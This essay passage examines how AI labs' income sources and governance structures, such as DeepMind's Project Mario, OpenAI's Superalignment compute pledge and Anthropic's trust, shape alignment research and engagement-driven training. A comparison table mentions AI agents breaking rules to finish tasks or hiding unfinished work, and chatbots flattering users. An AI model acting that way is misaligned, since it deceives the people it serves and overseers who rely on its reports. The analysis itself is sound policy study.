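Research costs money long before it earns any, and a lab without a parent has to get that money from investors or customers. In Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*, Hassabis's biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, says the sale to Google let DeepMind's scientists work on problems such as protein folding without worrying much about revenue. Hassabis told Axios at Davos in January 2026 that he felt no immediate pressure to make "knee-jerk decisions" about advertising. Friar defended OpenAI's advertisements at the same meeting.

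DeepMind's founders once tried to become independent of Google's money, and according to Mallaby, they persuaded the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion to help. At the rate OpenAI expected to burn cash in 2026, $1 billion would last about eight days. An independent DeepMind would have needed far more, and might well have sold chatbot subscriptions and advertisements to get it.

This argument is strong when applied to research that is expensive and useless to customers for years. It is less convincing for alignment research, which costs much less than training a frontier model. Anthropic published more alignment papers than Google DeepMind in 2025, despite DeepMind's access to Google's money. Independent labs can also have large reserves. Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, and a source told Forlini that OpenAI had $130 billion on its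 balance sheet.

A parent company can also grow impatient for a return on its money. Olson reported in January that Google, too, was preparing to put advertisements in its chatbot. Google still has one advantage over OpenAI, because a lab that depends on new investors has to impress them every time it runs short of money. In December, OpenAI was struggling to raise $20 billion even after lowering both its target and its valuation.

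### Comparing labs by who pays them

A lab's source of income explains more of these cases than who owns it. The table groups the labs by their main commercial incentive, though most have more than one.

| Main source of income | Examples | What the company gains from | Likely failure | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Meta; much of Google | Visits and time in which to show advertisements | Flattery and needless conversation | Meta trained companion characters on engagement signals; Google hasn't disclosed its practice |
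| Consumer subscriptions, with advertising and business sales | OpenAI | People who return and renew | Flattery and dependence | A daily-user goal and the GPT-4o update |
| Companions | Character.AI; part of xAI's business | Attachment to a character | Dependence, especially among children | Long daily use and the lawsuit over a teenager's death |
| Business usage | Anthropic; mostly Microsoft and Amazon | More work given to agents | Breaking rules to finish a task, or hiding that it is unfinished | Claude's actions on real websites and in security tests |

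Grouped this way, OpenAI looks more like Meta than like Anthropic, although neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a parent. Microsoft, which owns its lab, has incentives closer to Anthropic's. When Leike and, two years later, Vallone moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, they also moved from a lab paid largely by consumers to one paid largely by businesses.

But the source of a lab's income doesn't explain whether it does alignment research. Mistral, which sells mostly to businesses and governments, had no papers in the Future of Life Institute's count, while Google DeepMind had 40. Business customers give a lab less reason than consumers do to flatter people, but little more reason to study how a future system might escape human control.

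Even a perfect pattern among so few companies would be hard to interpret. Suppose someone ranked seven labs on honesty, and the three paid mainly by businesses took the top three places. Luck alone would produce that result only once in 35 times, but companies don't get their customers at random. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of concerns about safety, and the same beliefs may have led them both to fund alignment research and to avoid building a business that depends on users' attention. The source of their income could then have little effect of its own.

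OpenAI and Character.AI adopted product metrics without having a consumer parent, and Google DeepMind, which has one, does serious alignment research. These few cases show that both outcomes are possible, but not how much difference a parent makes on average.

Studying how one company changes would be more informative than comparing more companies. OpenAI began selling advertisements in 2026 under the same leaders and owners. Outsiders could run the same tests for flattery on its models from before and after, and on Anthropic's models from the same months, to see whether flattery increased only in OpenAI's. They would still have to separate the effect of advertising from that of everything else OpenAI changed that year, including the models themselves.

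## Which arrangements keep research apart from product metrics?

OpenAI set a goal for daily users even though it had no parent company demanding one, so a lab may need protection from its own managers as well as from an owner. Boards and trusts limit who has the authority to overrule whom. The most ambitious attempt so far focused on authority, and it failed. Reserved compute protects the research agenda. Separating teams and restricting metrics mainly protect training.

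### Project Mario

DeepMind's founders feared losing their independence before they sold the lab to Google in 2014. They sold because the money would keep the lab running and let them concentrate on science, then spent years trying to limit Google's control. Several people familiar with the effort say the founders thought AI would be developed responsibly only if Google's need for profit had no hold on DeepMind.

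In their first attempt, in 2015, Hassabis tried and failed to make DeepMind a separate Alphabet company. Ruth Porat, then Alphabet's finance chief, was among the executives who opposed him. The self-driving car unit, now Waymo, soon became a separate Alphabet company, but unlike DeepMind, it could expect to find customers outside Google.

*The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026) describes Project Mario, the DeepMind founders' continued campaign to leave Google's direct control. They proposed a board with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. DeepMind's leaders told staff at a retreat in Scotland in 2017 that they planned to break away, according to three people familiar with the event.

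Such a board would have needed five votes to make a decision. If DeepMind and Alphabet had disagreed about releasing a model, each would have needed two of the three independents. If each independent had been equally likely to take either side, each company would have won half the time. If one independent had always sided with Alphabet, Alphabet would have needed only one of the other two and would have won three times in four. The choice of independents would therefore have mattered as much as their number. Even if the board had often sided with DeepMind, it couldn't have supplied DeepMind with chips, and Alphabet could have responded to a lost vote by cutting DeepMind's budget.

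The founders considered other structures too. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the options included a partial spinout and a legal structure used by nonprofit groups. In a partial spinout, Alphabet would have shared ownership with others. A nonprofit structure would have removed shareholders with a claim on the profits, but the research would still have needed funding. The $1 billion that Reid Hoffman pledged was an alternative to Alphabet's money, but it would have lasted only about six months at DeepMind's average rate of spending between 2020 and 2024.

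DeepMind's founders had asked for a board on which Alphabet held a third of the seats, but Alphabet called off the talks in April 2021. According to Singh, an ethics board staffed mostly with Google executives would review the lab's work instead. Google has since said only that DeepMind looked for the best structure for its goals and that "naturally that evolves over time".

Mallaby's account draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis and on interviews with Mustafa Suleyman, the co-founder from whom Hassabis is now estranged. It is therefore more reliable where the two agree, but both wanted independence, so Alphabet's reasons may deserve more sympathy than either man would give them.

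The plan was weak because Alphabet already owned DeepMind and had to consent to any limit on its own power. The founders had lost most of their leverage when they sold. But an agreement made before a sale may not last either. The founders got their promise about military use in 2014, and Google still signed its classified agreement with the US Defense Department in 2026.

It is also unclear how well the board would have kept out product metrics. DeepMind had no consumer product at the time, and its founders were worried about who would control very powerful AI. A board of nine might have debated whether to bring the Gemini app team into the lab in 2024, but it would probably never have heard about smaller changes, such as engineers giving thumbs-up ratings a little more weight in training.

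DeepMind had no board of its own, so it relied heavily on Hassabis's personal standing at Google to protect its research. That protection was always temporary, and it weakened when he stepped back in August 2026.

### Twenty percent of which computers?

A simpler arrangement is reserved compute, where a company sets aside chips for alignment research so that researchers don't have to compete with product launches for them. OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in July 2023, when it created its Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem over the next four years.

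Six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that it never got close to that amount (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*). Kahn reports that the team got its chips through OpenAI's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between budget meetings, but the company's leaders routinely turned them down. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. It disbanded the team, which had about 25 people left, in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it.

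One of Kahn's sources said nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% a year for four years, or 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for the first three years and the rest in the fourth. All of these are percentages of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so they would become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more. The table shows what that share would have been under each reading if OpenAI's compute had tripled every year, a rate chosen only for illustration.

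| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 amount every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| 5% every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 1% for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

*Share of OpenAI's total compute in that year.*

Even on the most generous reading, alignment gets less than 1% of the company's compute by the fourth year, a smaller share than a newspaper reader in 2023 would reasonably have expected.

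In the summer of 2024, US senators sent OpenAI a letter asking whether it planned to honour the commitment (U.S. Senate, 2024). OpenAI replied that it had always meant the 20% to go to safety work across the company, "not just to a specific team", and that it continued to uphold the promise. Altman repeated this on X, NDTV reported.

The original announcement partly supports him. In it, OpenAI called Superalignment its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute, so the common description of the promise as 20% for one team is too strong. But OpenAI promised the compute for aligning superintelligence, and described its existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT as separate. If it now counts all safety work towards the 20%, a filter that stops ChatGPT from insulting users could use up compute meant for aligning superintelligence. OpenAI might well have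 paid for that filter anyway, because it helps keep users.

Kahn's account doesn't show that user numbers caused the shortage. Five sources said it got worse after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, the team's co-leader, voted as a board member to fire Altman and staff forced Altman's return. Another source said the problems had existed from the start. Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to argue successfully for chips, so the boardroom dispute may have hurt the team as much as ChatGPT's growth did. In either case, the guarantee gave the team little protection without someone powerful to enforce it.

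A company could make a better promise by committing a specific number of chip-hours or a share of the current year's total, defining which work counts, and having someone without a product target approve requests. It would then publish what the researchers had used. Finance departments would be tempted to reassign idle reserved chips, particularly when cloud customers are waiting, but the research team could lend them out with the right to take them back at a few days' notice. The company could still cancel the scheme, but the cancellation would be visible.

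### A trust that chooses directors

Anthropic has tried to limit its managers through its legal structure. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of its board, according to the October 2026 filing for its share sale. The trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, so a trustee doesn't lose money on shares by backing a director who is willing to delay a profitable model. A single share, held through a company of the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost every other question. The founders' control ends if fewer than three of them remain in that company for 90 days.

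The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended. When Anthropic first described the trust in 2023, it said that sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Suppose a similar rule applied to the listed company and the founders' 50.1% share counted in full. With a 75% threshold, the founders would need another 24.9 points, or about half of everyone else's votes. With an 85% threshold, they would need about 70% of the others' votes. In either case, a hostile group of investors couldn't remove the trust against the founders' wishes. The founders could remove it much more easily, so the trust protects Anthropic's mission better from outsiders than from the founders.

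The trust influences training only indirectly. Trustees choose directors, directors appoint and supervise the chief executive, and the chief executive's staff decide what to reward. Trustees could do little about a harmful reward that no director had heard of. Although trustees are kept from holding the company's stock, the directors they choose can still bring consumer thinking to the board. In 2025 the trust appointed Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix, a business that depends on keeping its subscribers. He may be an excellent director, and may even recognise an engagement problem sooner than a scientist would.

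OpenAI's board used its formal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. The staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and several of the directors who had voted against him left. A charter can't stop employees with valuable shares from threatening to resign, so Anthropic's trustees would face a similar test if they ever elected directors who blocked a model that employees and investors badly wanted to release.

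### A duty of loyalty to users

Trusts and boards protect a general mission, while *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) starts from the individual user. A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee, who has power over another person's interests and must use it for that person's benefit. Lange, a philosopher at Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität München, argues that AI developers are in this position when people rely on an assistant for months. The developer controls the assistant's training, memory and persona, none of which the user can inspect. The assistant's apparent attention and concern also encourage the user to trust that it is on her side.

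Lange concludes from this that developers have a duty of loyalty, which forbids them to put their own interest in engagement ahead of the user's interests. A developer can breach this duty without hurting anyone. Lange compares this to a trustee who puts a client's money into a business she profits from. The trustee has done wrong even if the investment succeeds, because nobody can rely on her judgment when she stands to gain. By the same reasoning, a company that trained an assistant to maximise return visits would be at fault even if the assistant gave good advice.

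The duty permits some user signals. Lange separates signals that track benefit to the user, which a loyal developer should pursue, from satisfaction ratings, which are an imperfect stand-in. Relying on ratings is at first a question of competence. It becomes disloyal if the developer knows the ratings are misleading but doesn't fix the problem because doing so would reduce engagement. Measures tied to retention or revenue create the conflict directly. OpenAI's thumbs-up reward would count as a satisfaction rating, and the return visits that reportedly favoured the HH update would count as a retention measure.

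Lange's main remedy is to separate the people answerable for engagement from those who design training, evaluation and the rules for when a chatbot intervenes. Lange also recommends that independent reviewers check training against users' interests, and that the company record why it made each decision and name the person responsible. These measures protect training most directly. The multitask model also supports giving measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people.

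Separation worked reasonably well for older professions because the conflicting interest was distinct from the work, as a financial adviser's commission is distinct from her advice. Lange doubts that it will work as easily for AI, because the engagement metric can also be the model's training target. Moving the engagement team elsewhere achieves nothing if its metric still supplies the reward. As a last resort, the proposal therefore requires a developer to stop the conflicted activity if it can neither remove the conflict nor keep it from affecting its judgment.

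No company has adopted the whole scheme, so there is no record of how it performs. Legal scholars have objected to earlier, broader proposals to treat online platforms as fiduciaries, partly because applying the label might displace stronger regulation. Lange limits the idea to long-term use of assistants and offers it as a complement to regulation. Lange also acknowledges that companies could appoint reviewers and file the records without changing the incentives.

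The duties can also conflict. Suppose a developer makes its assistant disagree with users more often, for their own good, and accepts a loss of engagement. Lange would call this loyal but a possible breach of good faith, because users who relied on the old assistant never agreed to the developer's idea of what is good for them. A company removing flattery would have to justify the change and consider letting users choose. If many users chose flattery, loyalty alone wouldn't determine what the company should do.

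### Rules for the metric itself

Instead of reorganising, a company could ban engagement signals from training. The ban would work only if it covered every route by which those signals reach a model. A company that banned rewards for thumbs-up ratings could still release whichever version brought the most people back, or ask paid raters to prefer engaging answers.

But a ban on collecting the data would go too far, because safety staff need usage records to find harms that build up too slowly for a user to notice. Lange argues that developers also have a duty of care, which includes looking for these harms. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night for four months may not notice that she is becoming more isolated, but the developer could see the pattern across thousands of people.

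A workable rule might let developers use user data to find where a model goes wrong, but not to decide which answer is better. In the café case, the woman's sudden exit could flag the conversation for review. A reviewer who knew something about small businesses, but not whether she had come back, would then choose between the corrective answer and the flattering one. This costs more than counting clicks, and reviewers enjoy flattery too, but at least they wouldn't be rewarded for bringing users back.

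Another rule would make companies publish the measures they use to approve launches. For each release, a company would list what its A/B tests compared, which safety results could block the launch, and who made the decision when the two conflicted. OpenAI's second account of the GPT-4o episode came fairly close to this, but only after the harm. The rule would mostly address authority over launches, since it would expose an executive who chose a popular model over a safer one. It would also help outsiders work out what influences training.

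The European Union's Digital Services Act sets a modest precedent by requiring online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems. Such explanations can be true but nearly useless, as when a company says it shows people what is most relevant to them. A more informative disclosure would state how much engagement the company is willing to give up for other goals. For example, Facebook could have published a log of the models it discarded for reducing engagement too much, with the loss that ruled out each one, so that users could see how large a loss it considered unacceptable.

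### What companion-chatbot laws require

Lawmakers have focused on chatbots that people treat as friends or partners. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts and to refer users to crisis services. Operators must also remind users that they are not talking to a human at least every three hours of continued conversation. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

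California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might be misled, and to publish a procedure for dealing with users' suicidal thoughts. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also suggest a break every three hours and take measures against sexually explicit images. From July 2027, operators must report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

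Neither law prohibits training a companion to increase the time users spend with it. An early version of the California bill would have restricted rewards given at unpredictable intervals to keep people engaged, the technique that makes slot machines hard to leave, but legislators removed that provision before passing the bill. The laws therefore address some of the worst effects of an engagement metric but don't restrict its use. A companion could remind a lonely user every three hours that it is software and still spend the time in between persuading him not to go out.

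China's internet regulator came closer to proposing a rule about the metric itself. Its December 2025 draft on humanlike AI services said providers must not design for addiction or the replacement of social contact, and called for a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use. A ban on a goal is hard to enforce because a company can describe the same target as loyalty or satisfaction. An inspector would need the training records, which is one reason Lange's audit trail would be useful even to someone who rejects the rest of the theory.

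Some of the most prominent enforcement has used older laws. Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of the companion app Replika €5 million in 2025 over its handling of personal data and failure to check ages. Kentucky sued Character.AI under its consumer protection law in January 2026. The action closest to the question of metrics came in September 2025, when the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they make money from engagement with companion chatbots. The FTC was conducting a study, which carried no penalties, but it sought information that no company had volunteered.

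### Does separation cut researchers off?

Researchers need access to the models they study. When OpenAI disbanded Superalignment, it moved the remaining staff into its wider research organisation so that they would no longer be "cloistered", the word Holmes uses in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argued for "a very tight feedback loop" and close testing of models under development. They have a point, because a team that works alone on theories of future AI may solve problems that never arise, and it will hear about a new training method only after the company has used it. Members of Google's responsibility team had similar fears when the company moved them out of DeepMind.

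But Kahn's sources complained mainly about a shortage of chips, which sitting closer to the ChatGPT team would not have fixed. Working near a product team can also take time away from research. Two weeks before a launch, a product manager with a bug to fix will ask whoever is nearby and competent, and an alignment researcher on the same team will find it hard to refuse.

A company can free researchers from product targets and still give them access to the model. They could work beside the Gemini engineers, use the same unreleased versions and read the same training logs, but report to someone whose pay doesn't depend on how many people use the app. Lange wants outside reviewers of a developer's monitoring to see its training data and even its cost models, and to have the authority to publish what they find. Those terms would be better than many employees have. The company would have to put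 them in writing, with a date by which researchers receive each new model, because a busy launch team would otherwise tend to send it late.

Distance from colleagues is a poor measure of independence anyway. Meta houses its frontier lab behind special badges, but Zuckerberg's office is inside.

The right amount of separation also depends on the research. Studying whether a future model could deceive its overseers requires the strongest model available and a lot of compute, but not daily usage figures. A researcher studying emotional dependence needs to see how real people use the product over months, and often needs a product team to test a remedy. Moving that researcher far from the product would leave them little to study. Putting them under the head of the app would give them plenty of data, but also a manager with a reason to dislike their findings.
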